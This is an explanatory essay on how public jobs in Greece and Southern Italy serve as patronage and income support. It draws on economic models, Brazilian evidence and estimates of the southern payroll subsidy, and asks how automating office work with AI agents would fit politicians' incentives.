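# Automating public administration where state jobs double as patronage and welfare

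## What does it mean for a state job to be patronage and welfare?

Public administration is the everyday office work of a state, such as keeping registers, checking applications, issuing permits and paying benefits. In some countries, jobs doing this work also serve as welfare, because households live on them where private work is scarce, and as patronage, because politicians give them to supporters. Greece and Italy are familiar European examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good deal of office work, and whether it will do so in such countries depends partly on what happens to the jobs' other uses.

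Calabria, in the far south of Italy, has many public jobs like that of a clerk in a small town's registry office, and the national government has been adding to them. The Italian Government's *New talent to boost Italy's southern regions* announced a competition to hire 2,200 officials on permanent contracts for the Department for Cohesion Policy and for local authorities in Calabria and six other regions of the south and the islands. European and national funds pay for the scheme.

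The clerk records births and deaths, checks who lives where and issues certificates, and the post also provides an income. Italian public employees earned 35,350 euros on average in 2024, according to INPS's *Osservatorio lavoratori pubblici* (2025), the yearly count by Italy's social security institute. A town clerk may earn more or less, but the salary comes every month, however many people visit the office, and in a town with few private employers it may also support a partner and a grown-up child. The public wage premium is how much more a public job pays than a private one for a similar worker. Where it is high, a household that loses the post would not recover all the lost income through another job.

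The post may also create a political tie. If a councillor arranged the clerk's first contract, the clerk now owes the councillor something, and the clerk's relatives may too. *Democratic Backsliding and the Politicization of Public Employment* (Bunce, Pepinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments that control public jobs in this way can reward supporters with posts and press public employees into campaign work. Its evidence comes from Eastern Europe and a global sample, so it establishes the mechanism in general but not its extent in Calabria.

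A state job need not produce a service, an income and a political tie all at once. A clerk with no party connections who wins the job in an anonymous examination earns an income and provides a service, but no politician gains a follower. A mayor who invents a post with almost no duties creates an income and a political tie but hardly any service. A nurse who got the job through a party may still be excellent at it, in which case the post produces all three.

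Patronage means giving public jobs to political supporters, or to people expected to become supporters. The term refers to how someone got a job, so a patronage job can still be useful. Clientelism is the broader exchange of votes or political work for personal benefits, such as a job or a faster building permit. *Modernizing Greece*, an opinion piece by a Greek student at Harvard in the HKS Student Review, describes permits and licences that stalled for weeks unless someone "helped" to move the paperwork along. Such favours depend on discretion, which is an official's or politician's freedom to decide a case. Patronage and discretion therefore reinforce each other, since a loyal clerk is more useful to a politician if the clerk can hold up a file.

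"Welfare" here refers loosely to the implicit subsidy in a state job. People don't apply for a clerk's post as a benefit, and budgets don't list it as one, but in Southern Italy the subsidy is large enough that economists have tried to measure it.

### How people get state jobs in Greece and Italy

Both countries distinguish permanent staff, who have legal protection against dismissal, from fixed-term staff, whose contracts expire unless someone decides to renew them. According to INPS, 83.1% of public employees in Italy had permanent contracts in 2024, which leaves about 632,000 without one.

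The official route into a state job is a competitive examination. In Greece, a central body called the Supreme Council for Civil Personnel Selection (ASEP) supervises hiring. Repeated amendments to the older rules led to a new law in 2021, whose hiring methods include a nationwide written examination (Metinoglou, 2024). Candidates sit the examination first and apply for particular posts afterwards. In June 2026, ASEP took applications for 4,747 posts from university graduates who had already sat it (Euro2day, *AΣEP's notice for 4,747 permanent staff vacancies*, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025) lists Greece with Chile, Israel and Korea as countries where central institutions keep more of the power over recruitment instead of leaving it to each ministry.

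All this makes it hard for a minister to choose a particular person. Hiring remains political, though, because a government still decides how many posts to open, in which towns, for which qualifications and how soon before an election. The examination can also be bypassed. Protothema's *Abolition of civil service permanency* (2025), from a Greek newspaper, notes that illegal or irregular appointments continue despite the strict procedures, especially in local government.

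Italy's competitions are more scattered. Paolo Zangrillo, the minister for public administration, said in August 2025 that public bodies had published more than 11,000 calls for over 100,000 positions in seven months (LaPresse, 2025). That is about nine posts per call. A small competition for a few local posts is probably easier to tailor to a favoured candidate than a national examination, though the minister's figures don't measure how often this happens.

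Fixed-term contracts offer a way around the examination. A typical notice, gov.gr's *Apply for a job at the DYPA nursery schools* (2025), advertised ninety jobs in the nurseries of the Greek public employment service. The contracts ran to the end of August 2025, and the service could renew them if the programme continued. Temporary funding is a legitimate reason to hire temporary staff. But a fixed-term contract gives a politician two chances to intervene, at hiring and at renewal, while an examination gives only one. Renewal may matter more because it recurs and the employee knows it will.

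Greek public bodies once made heavy use of fixed-term contracts. The legal study *Fixed-term contracts and principle of equal treatment in Greece* describes them as the most efficient way around the strict hiring law and the body that supervised it. In the early 2000s, almost 30% of the public workforce was on repeatedly renewed contracts, although most of these workers were meeting permanent needs of the state.

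People on such contracts want to stay, and the last route is conversion to permanent status. Greece responded to the build-up with a constitutional amendment that forbids turning fixed-term contracts into indefinite ones. But in 2011 the Greek Supreme Court ruled by 26 votes to 19 that cleaners at OPAP, then the state gambling monopoly, were entitled to permanent contracts, as Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, reports. The cleaners had worked on contracts renewed every year since 1989. The ruling covered in principle only people who had started before 2001, met a lasting need and gone to court within three months of losing their contract.

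Politicians can act for far larger groups at once. In March 2015 the Greek government announced that it would make 40,000 people in central and local bodies tenured civil servants, according to Protothema's *Govt announces public sector hirings, rehirings* (2015). These employees already had permanent contracts under private employment law, but would gain the stronger protection of civil servants. When asked how Greece's creditors would react, the minister said the government would negotiate.

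In Italy, the general rule turned a series of fixed-term contracts into a permanent one after 36 months with the same employer. According to a union's complaint to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, the state argued in court that this rule did not bind public bodies, citing Article 97 of the constitution, which makes competition the normal way into public employment. Governments then created special routes to permanent jobs instead. A decree under former minister Giampiero D'Alia let people with three years of temporary service in the previous five seek permanent posts through selective procedures, as FIRSTonline's *Basta precari nella Pa, ecco il decreto* reported.

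Clerks, technicians and caretakers in Italian state schools start on fixed-term contracts and can become permanent only through competitions reserved for people with at least two years' service. These competitions have no precise timetable, so thousands of workers have had to wait for a government to choose to hold one. In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the system breaches European rules on fixed-term work, according to Agence Europe's *Italian recruitment system for administrative and technical staff in state education*.

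Converting temporary jobs into permanent ones is often not patronage, or not quite. After more than twenty years in the same job, the OPAP cleaners had a strong claim on grounds of fairness. A law that converts a whole category also benefits people who vote for the opposition. But conversion does reward people who were hired outside the normal process, and it gives future applicants reason to think a temporary contract may be worth a favour.

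### How large the public sector is

Southern European countries have a reputation for patronage, but their public sectors are not unusually large. The table shows government employment as a percentage of all employment. The figures for 2007, before the financial crisis, come from the OECD (2023). Those for 2019 come from a copy of OECD data on the Dutch investors' site IEX. The average in that copy matches the one the OECD published for that year.

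| | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Spain | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| Portugal | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Italy | 14.5% | 13.2% |
| OECD average | 18.2% | 17.9% |

All four countries were below the average in both years, so the crisis cuts do not explain their low shares. Newer figures are harder to compare but show the same pattern. Greece was at 16.1% in 2021, against an average of 18.6%, according to the OECD. OECD's *Employment in general government* gives an average of 18.4% for 2023. In Portugal, government employment was 13.8% of the active population in 2024, according to Pordata's *Employment in General Government as a % of active population*. The active population includes the unemployed, so the government's share of people in work was somewhat higher. The Portuguese total is also growing. According to DGAEP (2026), the government's office for public employment, it reached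 768,378 jobs in June 2026, with local government growing faster than central government.

Italy had 5.6 public employees for every 100 inhabitants and Spain 7.4, against 8.3 in France and 8.5 in the United Kingdom, according to FPA's *Lavoro Pubblico 2025* (2025). *Public Employment in Europe* (Prorok and Baumgartner, 2026) ranks Italy last in the EU on this measure in 2023, but ranks Germany last, at 11.5%, for public employment as a share of all employment. A smaller part of the population must therefore have a job in Italy than in Germany. Public jobs can thus weigh heavily in a country's labour market even when there are few of them, because other jobs are also scarce.

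The size of a country's public sector neither proves nor rules out patronage. Sweden has the EU's highest share of public employment, 28.3%, and Prorok and Baumgartner attribute the Nordic figures to a broad welfare state. The share also depends heavily on whether teachers and nurses are public employees or work for private or charitable bodies that the state pays, which varies by country. National totals don't show where the jobs are or how people got them. They also cover only general government, which leaves out many state-owned companies, where politicians may also have jobs to give.

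Most state employees do not do office work, so what AI could do in an office concerns only a minority of them. In Italy, according to INPS, schools account for 39.6% of public employees, the health service for 20%, and the armed forces, police and fire brigades for 13.9%, which together make nearly three in four. Regions, provinces and municipalities employ 14.9%, or about 557,000 people. These categories only roughly separate office work from other work, since schools and hospitals also have clerks and municipalities also employ people who don't work at desks.

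### What a machine can replace

The Calabrian town may first put its paper registers into a database. This is digitisation, moving records and procedures onto computers whether or not people still make the decisions. The clerk types instead of writing by hand, but is as necessary as before. Automation goes further and has a machine do a task that a person did. An AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps, might read a request for a certificate, check it against the register, and issue the document. To estimate how many jobs this could affect, researchers often measure AI exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the number of jobs lost.

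A productivity gain doesn't necessarily put jobs at risk either. It means more or better output from the same resources, or the same output from fewer. The town could keep its clerk and answer requests in a day instead of a month. Jobs are at risk only if the town wants the same output from fewer people.

Under Article 103 of the Greek constitution, civil servants are permanent for as long as their posts exist, as Protothema explains. If a machine does all of a Greek clerk's work, the post still legally exists until someone in government decides to abolish it, and that person must face the clerk, the clerk's family and the union.

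A quieter way to shrink a workforce is attrition, or not replacing people who retire or leave. Governments often set a replacement ratio, such as one hire for every five departures (1:5). Italy could cut many jobs this way, since 56% of its central administration staff were 55 or older in 2023, against 27% across the OECD. The minister, Zangrillo, said that hiring freezes had reduced the administration by nearly 300,000 employees over ten years, and that more than 350,000 people had joined in 2023 and 2024. Many of the newcomers replaced people who were leaving, so the workforce did not grow by 350,000. Zangrillo nevertheless presented the hiring as a reversal and promised new jobs beyond the replacement of retirees. Offices may well have needed the staff, but attrition continues only while governments are willing to leave posts empty.

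When a post is automated through attrition, the current clerk keeps the job, but a young person in the same town who hoped to have it next loses that chance, and the councillor loses the chance to help them get it. The machine may issue certificates better than the clerk did, but it doesn't bring a wage into a household and can't canvass for anyone. Demand for the income and the political tie remains as strong as before, so people will seek them through a different post, a temporary contract, or a rule that a person must countersign the machine's work. A government could in principle automate the work and send the household money instead, but politicians have reasons to prefer giving jobs to giving cash.

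## Why do politicians reward supporters with jobs instead of money?

A candidate for mayor who wants to buy a vote with cash cannot count on the voter to keep the deal, and the voter cannot count on the candidate. If the candidate hands over 200 euros before the election, the voter can keep the money and vote for someone else, because the ballot is secret. If the candidate promises to pay afterwards, the voter has little reason to believe it, because a mayor who has already won gains nothing by paying. The deal is illegal, so neither of them can go to court to enforce it.

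Economists have two main explanations for why politicians so often use jobs instead. One is that a job makes both promises believable, and the other is that it hides the transfer from the taxpayers who fund it. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different outcomes once a machine can do the work.

### How a job makes both promises believable

In *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, Robinson and Verdier formally model the first explanation. No outsider will enforce the bargain, so each side must want to keep its word when the time comes. A job can give both sides a reason to do so if it meets four conditions.

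First, the politician must still want to hire someone after winning. A new mayor needs people to keep the registers and clean the streets, so the promise of a job costs much less to keep than a promise of cash. Second, the job must be worth more to the supporter than the next best option, a surplus economists call a rent. In the model, this rent can arise because staff are hard to supervise. An employer who can't watch everyone all day pays somewhat more than the going rate, so people have something to lose if they slack off. Third, the job must be selective, meaning the mayor can give it to one person and not to the neighbours. Fourth, it must be reversible, meaning a rival who wins the next election can take it away.

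Together, these conditions make the supporter's future income depend on one politician's success. The clerk now has a personal reason to want the mayor re-elected, so the mayor doesn't need to check how the clerk voted.

The supporter's calculation, in a much simpler form than the published model, is to help the politician when

(p₁ − p₀) × R > c

where R is the extra income from the job over the next term, p₁ is the politician's chance of winning with the supporter's help, p₀ is the chance without it, and c is what the help costs in time or in voting against one's convictions. For a single ballot, p₁ − p₀ is close to zero. It is much larger for someone who can bring in a big family or canvass a district for a month. On this logic politicians should give jobs mainly to people who deliver many votes, and the Brazilian evidence below bears that out.

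The bargain harms people outside it because a politician who has to make job offers attractive enough to hold supporters no longer hires simply to produce services. In the model, the supply of public goods suffers. Robinson and Verdier find that this kind of redistribution is relatively attractive where inequality is high and productivity is low. Low productivity probably matters because private employers pay little, which makes an ordinary public salary attractive, and because the economy loses little output when somebody leaves private work for a public job.

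The waste grows when political stakes and inequality are high, and when money matters less than ideology. Ideology presumably adds to the waste because a voter who dislikes the mayor's party on principle needs a bigger reward to change sides, so the politician has to distort hiring further.

Southern Italy roughly fits this description. Public wages are nearly uniform across the country, while private-sector opportunities are worse in the South. In *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (2001), Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno classed about half of the southern public wage bill in the 1990s as a subsidy.

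### Hiding a transfer in the payroll

In Robinson and Verdier's explanation, the supporter knows what the job is worth. The second explanation concerns the people who pay for the job and don't know whether it is needed.

Alesina and colleagues use teachers to illustrate how public jobs can disguise redistribution. Suppose voters in northern Italy would reject a tax that paid cash to the South. The government can instead hire new teachers and place most of them in southern schools. Northern voters may accept this because they are unsure how many teachers the school system needs. Hiring may waste money compared with a cash payment, but it is politically feasible.

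The underlying model is by Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris (1995). In it, voters don't know whether a public project is worth its cost, or whether the politician proposing it serves the public or a favoured group. The argument depends on both kinds of uncertainty. If voters knew that the project was wasteful, proposing it would damage the politician as much as an open gift would. If they already knew whom the politician served, the politician would have no reputation to protect and might as well pay in cash, which is cheaper.

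*Redistributive Public Employment* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 2000) applied this idea to jobs and tested it on cities in the United States. City governments employed significantly more people where income inequality and ethnic fragmentation were higher. This fits the theory, since such cities are likely to face both more pressure to redistribute and more resistance to doing it openly. But the evidence is rather indirect. Unequal and divided cities may also need more police officers and social workers, and a correlation between cities can't easily separate that need from disguised redistribution.

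The disguise works as long as taxpayers can't tell how many staff a service requires, even if the job can't be withdrawn or goes to someone who isn't a supporter. The theory therefore explains well why a government would overstaff a whole region's schools, but is less helpful in explaining why a councillor would care which clerk gets a particular contract. Explaining patronage in the strict sense requires something like Robinson and Verdier's account.

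### What a permanent post still buys

The model's fourth condition fails for permanent staff. A Greek civil servant, for example, keeps the job whoever wins the next election. A tenured clerk's salary no longer depends on the patron, so by the model's logic the clerk can stop canvassing.

Some ties remain. The clerk may want a promotion, or a transfer from an island office to one near home, and a politician with friends in the ministry may be able to arrange either. The clerk may also have a daughter who needs a job. These are smaller versions of the same bargain, because the politician can still grant or refuse each favor. Nothing enforces gratitude, but people do feel it, and in a small town they may also lose face by openly deserting a benefactor. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many votes such ties are worth. They are probably weaker than the threat of losing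 one's income.

A fixed-term contract fits the model much better, because the worker risks losing the job at every renewal. When Greek public bodies relied heavily on such contracts, a large share of their jobs met the reversibility condition, at least on paper.

The politician's power to take a job back makes the supporter's promise credible, but it weakens the politician's own promise. If a mayor can dismiss a clerk the week after the election, offering a job is hardly better than offering cash. In *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution*, Enikolopov (2010) draws the opposite lesson about tenure from Robinson and Verdier's theory, which is that a public job is a credible promise of a stream of benefits as long as firing people is difficult.

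Enikolopov tested this on US local governments with more than 30,000 inhabitants. Some have an elected chief executive, such as a mayor, and others have a professional manager whom the council appoints. Those with elected executives had 5% to 7% more full-time staff, and the gap widened by another 2 to 4 percentage points in election years. For part-time staff, who are easier to dismiss, the main comparisons showed no significant difference. This supports the view that politicians prefer to give secure jobs. But Enikolopov also notes that part-time jobs lack many of the fringe benefits of full-time ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of job security from that of a job's value to the supporter.

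The length of a job contract affects both the politician's commitment and the supporter's loyalty. A two-year contract that is hard to break commits the mayor to employing a clerk for two years, and because it expires, the clerk has a reason to keep supporting the mayor. A permanent post commits the mayor indefinitely but gives the clerk little reason to stay loyal, so most of its political value comes before it is filled, while several families still hope to get it. A politician who relies on permanent posts therefore needs a steady supply of vacancies, whereas one who relies on fixed-term posts can win support repeatedly by renewing the same contract.

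### Do jobs follow votes?

The best evidence comes from Brazil, where researchers can link the names of political supporters to employment records for the entire public sector. Between 1997 and 2014, Brazil filled about 70% of public jobs through formal competitions based on exams, and people hired this way gain tenure after three years. Politicians have some discretion over who gets the remaining jobs, which include managerial posts, positions of trust and temporary jobs.

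Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, followed about two million people who had either run for a local council or donated to a local campaign. They compared the winner's and loser's supporters in mayoral elections decided by less than five percentage points, because a more popular party may attract people who would have found public jobs anyway. In such close races the two groups should be much alike beforehand, and they were in fact equally likely to hold a public job before the election.

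After the election, 22.5% of the losing side's supporters worked in the public sector. The share was 10.5 percentage points, or 47%, higher among the winning side's supporters. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists put the gap at 12.4 points for local politicians and 6.7 points for donors. Connections to the winner also raised a supporter's total earnings in the formal economy by 25% on average.

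Several findings suggest that mayors favour supporters in return for their support, rather than because they share the party's ideals. People who had recently switched to the winning party did about as well as long-standing loyalists. Supporters gained an advantage only in the municipality where they had campaigned or donated, and not in neighbouring towns that their party also governed. The advantage grew with the money they gave or the votes they brought in. When the party later lost power, its supporters immediately lost their jobs, so these jobs met the reversibility condition.

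Most of the effect came from jobs that required no examination. This is partly encouraging for Greece and Italy, because it suggests that examinations limit patronage where they apply. But it also suggests that patronage concentrates in the jobs they don't cover, such as the fixed-term contracts described earlier.

Colonnelli and colleagues also found that the least competent supporters gained the most from their connections. This was true on all three of their measures of competence: whether a person had the education the job required, previous earnings in the private sector, and the part of those earnings that age, schooling and type of job could not explain.

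Brollo, Forquesato and Gozzi (2017), in *To the Victor Belongs the Spoils*, also used close elections but studied a broader group, almost 15 million registered party members, and reached a milder conclusion. The winning party had 35% to 41% more members on the municipal payroll than the runner-up, but its new recruits were about as well qualified as members of the losing party, and somewhat better qualified in senior posts. The two results are partly compatible, because candidates and donors have done something specific for the party and may expect a reward, while many ordinary members have not. A mayor may also hire a party member as a manager to get policy carried out well.

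Brollo and colleagues also found that when a party lost office, its members tended to leave senior posts, but many in lower-ranked jobs stayed on. Mayors could apparently give party members permanent jobs, and did so at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a job has little influence over policy and is more likely to be a reward. Robinson and Verdier's model explains why politicians would prefer to reward supporters with jobs they can take back, but evidently they will also use jobs they can't.

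Patronage in Brazil can change, because mayors respond to its risks as well as its rewards. Using audits that the government assigned at random, León and Santos (2024), in *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection*, found that scrutiny reduced patronage and improved the quality of public employees.

### When political appointees do better work

Hiring less qualified people need not make public services worse, because they may work harder for an ally. Toral (2023) argues in *How Patronage Delivers* that political appointments can improve public services, based on evidence from municipal schools in Brazil. Politically appointed head teachers became less effective at raising pupils' learning once they lost their political connections. Those who met a learning target were less likely to lose their posts, so mayors evidently paid attention to results.

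Surveys of officials and politicians suggest that one reason is the closer relationship between politicians and their appointees. Appointees had more frequent contact with politicians than other officials did, trusted them more and agreed with them more often. For example, a head teacher who can ring the mayor may get the school roof repaired, and the mayor can use the power to replace the head teacher to demand better results.

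The study compares appointees with and without their connections, so a drop in performance when the connection breaks doesn't prove that appointees outperform people who won their posts in an examination. Dependence on a patron also does harm when power changes hands. Colonnelli and colleagues cite separate research in which a change of governing party led many teachers and head teachers to leave and made schooling worse.

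Toral adds a motive that both economic theories leave out. Politicians want officials they can monitor, reward and punish. This control can help them run better schools or, as Toral acknowledges, steal more easily. A mayor may therefore hesitate to replace a loyal clerk with software even if the clerk brings in no votes.

### A mayor's choice between a clerk and a machine

In an example with invented numbers, a registry clerk on a fixed-term contract costs a town 30,000 euros a year. An AI agent could issue the same certificates for 5,000 euros, saving 25,000. The contract is about to expire, and the mayor cares only about votes at the next election.

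If the mayor renews the clerk's contract, the clerk, some relatives and a little canvassing bring in six votes. If the mayor automates the work instead and uses the saving to lower local charges, thousands of residents each gain a few euros. Almost nobody notices, so the lower charges win perhaps two votes, and faster certificates win one more.

| The mayor's decision | Votes from the job | Votes from the saving | Votes from better service | Total |
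|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the clerk's contract | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Automate and lower local charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Automate, and the saving goes to the national government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Automate and employ the clerk in the town nursery for 25,000 euros | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The mayor renews the contract rather than lowering charges, even though this costs the town 25,000 euros a year, because the people who benefit from the job notice it, while the saving would be spread thinly. To change the decision, the saving and the better service would together have to win more than six votes. That could happen in a budget crisis, when 25,000 euros might keep a school bus running. It is less likely when someone else pays the salary, as in the third row. If a mayor in Calabria gave up a post paid for by national and European funds, the town might receive none of the money saved.

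The best option is the fourth row, in which the mayor automates the task but keeps the job at slightly lower pay, in a place where residents also value the work. Enikolopov found a similar pattern when US local governments privatised a service. Staff numbers fell in that service but rose in all the others. Total employment fell only under appointed managers, not under elected executives. Many elected mayors would plausibly treat AI the same way, accepting the software and moving the posts to other services.

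Career incentives may explain why city managers behaved differently from mayors. More than 90% of the former managers whose next job Enikolopov could trace stayed in the public sector, compared with 32% of the mayors. A manager who hopes to run a bigger city has more to gain from a reputation for efficiency than a mayor who will return to a law practice.

The two theories also suggest where the posts would go, though this too is inference, since neither Robinson and Verdier nor Coate and Morris were writing about AI. In the first theory, the promise of a job is believable because the new mayor will need somebody to do the work. If everyone knows that software issues the certificates, a promise of a job issuing them becomes less believable, and the mayor has to offer work that still needs a person. In the second theory, overstaffing survives because taxpayers can't judge how many staff an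 office needs. A neighbouring town that runs its registry with one clerk and an AI agent would give them a fairly good idea. Both theories suggest that the posts would move to care, maintenance and supervision, where machines can do less and outsiders find it harder to judge how many people are needed.

If a permanent post is politically valuable mainly because a politician can fill it when it falls vacant, attrition eliminates the post just when it is worth most to the politician. A politician might therefore prefer to automate the work while the current clerk, who has tenure anyway, stays in the post, and still fill the vacancy later.

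The table is also based on a mayor who acts alone while the opposition keeps all its patronage jobs. Elections depend on the parties' relative strength, so a rule that took the same number of posts from every party would hurt each party less than if it lost them alone. The political scientist Barbara Geddes similarly argued that parties become willing to give up patronage when their rivals have about as much of it to lose.

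## How much of the public payroll works as income support?

Part of a state salary may be income support rather than payment for work. Payroll records don't separate the two, so economists compare actual staffing and pay with a benchmark and treat the difference as a subsidy. Using this method on data from 1993 to 1997, Alesina and colleagues estimated that about half of the public wage bill in southern Italy was a subsidy. In 1995 unemployment was 21% in the South, about three times the northern rate.

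### The calculation for Southern Italy

A government can subsidise a region through its payroll by creating more posts than the region needs, by paying more than the work would otherwise earn there, or by doing both. The formula adds the two together:

TR = W × E × (Q + (1 − Q) × P)

TR is the transfer to the South, W is the average public wage there, and E is the number of public employees. Q is the share of posts above the benchmark, and P is the share of the wage above the benchmark. The whole salary of a surplus post counts as subsidy, but only the overpayment counts for the remaining posts. Multiplying P by (1 − Q) avoids counting the overpayment on surplus posts twice.

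Suppose a southern province has 100 public employees who each earn 30,000 euros, for a wage bill of 3 million euros. If 41% of the posts are surplus (Q = 0.41), those 41 posts cost 1.23 million euros. If 14.5% of each remaining employee's salary is overpayment (P = 0.145), the other 59 employees each receive 4,350 euros too much, which adds about 257,000 euros. The total subsidy is about 1.49 million euros, or 50% of the wage bill.

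Calculating Q requires a judgment about how many public employees the South should have. The simplest approach is to apply a northern ratio, but the result depends heavily on which ratio is used. In 1995 the North had 5.1 public employees per 100 residents and the South had 6.1. The gap was much wider per 100 people in work, at 12.4 and 22.1, because a far smaller share of southerners had a job of any kind. The table lists the surplus that Alesina and colleagues found with each benchmark, and the subsidy that follows if P is 0.145.

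| What should determine the number of public jobs | Surplus posts (Q) | Subsidy as a share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 19.6% | 31% |
| Labour force | 32.2% | 42% |
| Regional consumption | 37.6% | 47% |
| People in work | 43.5% | 52% |
| Regional output | 54.9% | 61% |
| Several factors, southern incomes raised by 25% | 38.5% | 47% |
| Several factors, southern incomes raised by 15% | 42.9% | 51% |

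The last two rows come from a regression that accounts for several regional differences at once. It draws on Wagner's law, the idea that the public sector grows as people become richer. Alesina and colleagues estimated how public employment in 43 northern provinces varied with income, the size of the service sector, the share of children and old people, the number of old people living without family, and urbanisation. They then predicted how many public employees each southern province would have if it followed the northern pattern. Because prices are lower in the South, they first raised southern incomes by 15% or 25%.

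The range of 38% to 43% reflects only the choice between those two price adjustments, so it understates the uncertainty. The regression explained just 18% of the variation between northern provinces, and none of its factors was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Alesina and colleagues describe the results as suggestive.

They estimated P in two ways. First, they calculated how much lower southern public wages would have to be to buy the same as northern ones. Italy had no official comparison of regional price levels, so they used price indices for thirteen cities to add up how far northern and southern prices had drifted apart between 1947 and 1995. This gave 14.3%, assuming that prices were similar at the start. That figure is probably too low, since property prices implied a much larger gap. The second method, wage regressions for the private sector, gave 15% to 18%.

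The other method estimates what southern public employees would earn if their advantage over private service workers were the same as in the North. Private service workers earned 7.2% less than public employees in the North and 24.9% less in the South, a difference of 17.7 points. The paper reports a difference of 15.6% when it excludes banks and insurers, which largely negotiate pay nationally, but its regression results (18.0% and 40.5%) imply 22.5 points. It also gives an overall range for P of about 11% to 18%, although none of the estimates it presents is as low as 11%.

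These inconsistencies hardly affect the total. With Q at 0.41, raising P from 0.145 to 0.20 increases the subsidy only from 50% to 53% of the wage bill. Published estimates of the subsidy range from 30% to 65%, depending mostly on how many posts one considers surplus.

### What the benchmarks assume

All of these estimates use the North as the baseline, so they understate the southern surplus if northern offices were themselves overstaffed and overstate it if those offices were understaffed. Northern public employees also earned more than similar private workers, and the calculation counts none of that premium as a subsidy.

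The benchmark based on people in work can also make a town look overstaffed when private jobs disappear. If a town has 100 public employees and 900 private ones, and half of the private jobs are lost, the public share of employment rises from 10% to 18%, even though the government has hired nobody and the schools have as many pupils as before. The output benchmark has the same problem, since it implies that a poor region should have fewer teachers per child than a rich one.

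Education and research accounted for about three-quarters of the gap in public employees per resident between South and North. But the South also had more children, and its primary school classes averaged 18 pupils against 16.2 in the North. These figures make it hard to argue that the additional teachers had no work to do. In health care, the South had fewer staff per resident than the North.

The case for a surplus is stronger for office work. The paper's two categories for national and regional administration together had 2.17 employees per 100 residents in the South and 1.76 in the North. That implies a surplus of 19% relative to population, or about 45% relative to people in work, which is close to the result for the whole payroll. The categories are broad and include people who don't do office work, but teachers clearly don't account for all of the southern excess.

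Southerners did not get better service from the additional staff. In the Bank of Italy's household survey, people rated their municipal offices on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.27 in the North and 4.60 in the South. In a test by the political scientist Robert Putnam, officials in the most efficient regions sent thorough replies to two out of three requests for information within a week. Officials in Calabria, Campania and Sardinia answered none of the requests until the researchers followed up in person. Bad service can have other causes, such as poor management or equipment. But if the South had more staff because it needed more administration, its residents would probably have noticed some benefit.

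This calculation estimates the number of surplus posts but doesn't identify particular clerks as surplus. An office with 41% too many people may have no idle employees because its procedures spread the work across everyone. Automating one of those procedures would then reveal an existing surplus.

### What a household gains from a public job

Unlike the transfer to a region, the gain to a family is the difference between the public salary and what its member would otherwise earn, which may be nothing. The Bank of Italy's survey of about 8,000 households gives an idea of this difference for people in full-time work.

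Alesina and colleagues compared hourly pay after tax for workers of similar education, experience and rank. The public wage premium was 12.5% in the North and 26% in the South. It was larger in the South because private pay for similar employees was about 19% lower there, while public pay was almost the same in both places.

Undeclared work could bias the figures in either direction, since private workers may earn more than they admit and public employees with short hours may have second jobs off the books. Eurofound also reports on a Bank of Italy study in which low pay at small companies played a major role in the Italian pay gap. If a public office resembles a large company, comparing its pay with a small workshop's exaggerates how far the state overpays. But for a family in a town that has only small workshops, the whole gap is a gain, because a workshop job is the alternative.

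The premium also leaves out job security, which is worth most where unemployment is high. Fixed-term staff have less of that security than permanent staff. In 2024, permanent employees of Italian regions, provinces and municipalities earned 32,571 euros on average, according to INPS, while fixed-term staff earned 22,223 euros because many worked only part of the year. Fixed-term posts, which suit a patron best, therefore provide weaker income support.

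Public jobs also tend to run in families. In the South, 33.9% of household heads' working children had a public job if they had a close relative in the public sector, compared with 14.9% of those without one. In the North, the figures were 13.1% and 10.8%. The link between household heads' jobs and their parents' jobs differed less between regions. About 49% of southern heads with a public-sector parent had a public job, compared with 24% of other southern heads. In the North, the shares were 36% and 18%.

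A parent may have put in a word with the right person, which would be favouritism. But a clerk's daughter may also know when the next competition opens and how to prepare for it, or may have grown up seeing a state job as the normal thing to want. The comparison doesn't adjust for education either, and teachers' children presumably study longer and qualify for more public posts. So the figures show that access to these jobs was unequal, but not that it was corrupt.

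These jobs are badly targeted as income support. Cash benefits usually go to people because they are poor or out of work, but these jobs went disproportionately to families that already had a public employee. Young adults from such families who failed to get a public post were also somewhat more likely to be unemployed, perhaps because they could afford to wait for the next competition. Alesina and colleagues also found that a larger public sector was associated with fewer people running their own businesses, after controlling for regional unemployment and output. They regard dependence on public jobs as self-reinforcing, because attractive public jobs make it harder for private employers to recruit, and a shortage of private jobs makes public ones more attractive.

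### Is the southern excess still there?

Southern Italy has lost municipal staff faster than the rest of the country. Between 2011 and 2021 their number fell by 24.3% in the South and 17.8% in the Centre and North, according to Istat (2024), the national statistical institute. Svimez (2024), a research association's yearly report on the southern economy, puts the fall by 2022 at 34% on the southern mainland and 18% to 20% elsewhere.

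A rough repeat of the old calculation for the whole payroll puts the South's surplus of public workers relative to population at about 7%, down from nearly 20%. INPS counted 1.24 million public workers in the South and the islands in 2024, or 33% of the national total, and about a third of Italians live there. That is roughly 6.3 public workers per 100 residents, compared with 5.8 in the North.

More of the surplus remains when public jobs are measured against total employment. Svimez (2025) reports that employment in the South rose by 8%, or nearly 500,000 people, between 2021 and 2024. Its figures imply that around 6.5 million people had jobs in the South and about 17.6 million in the Centre and North. Public workers were therefore around 19% of those in work in the South and 14% in the rest of Italy. With the Centre and North as the benchmark, about a quarter of southern public posts were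 surplus in 2024. The same comparison with the 1995 data gives 36%.

If P is still 0.145, the subsidy has fallen from about 45% to 36% of the southern public wage bill. This estimate is rough because INPS counts everyone with at least one paid day in the year, including supply teachers and soldiers, whereas the older data covered civilian employees. But only a large error would eliminate the excess on this measure or return it to its 1990s level.

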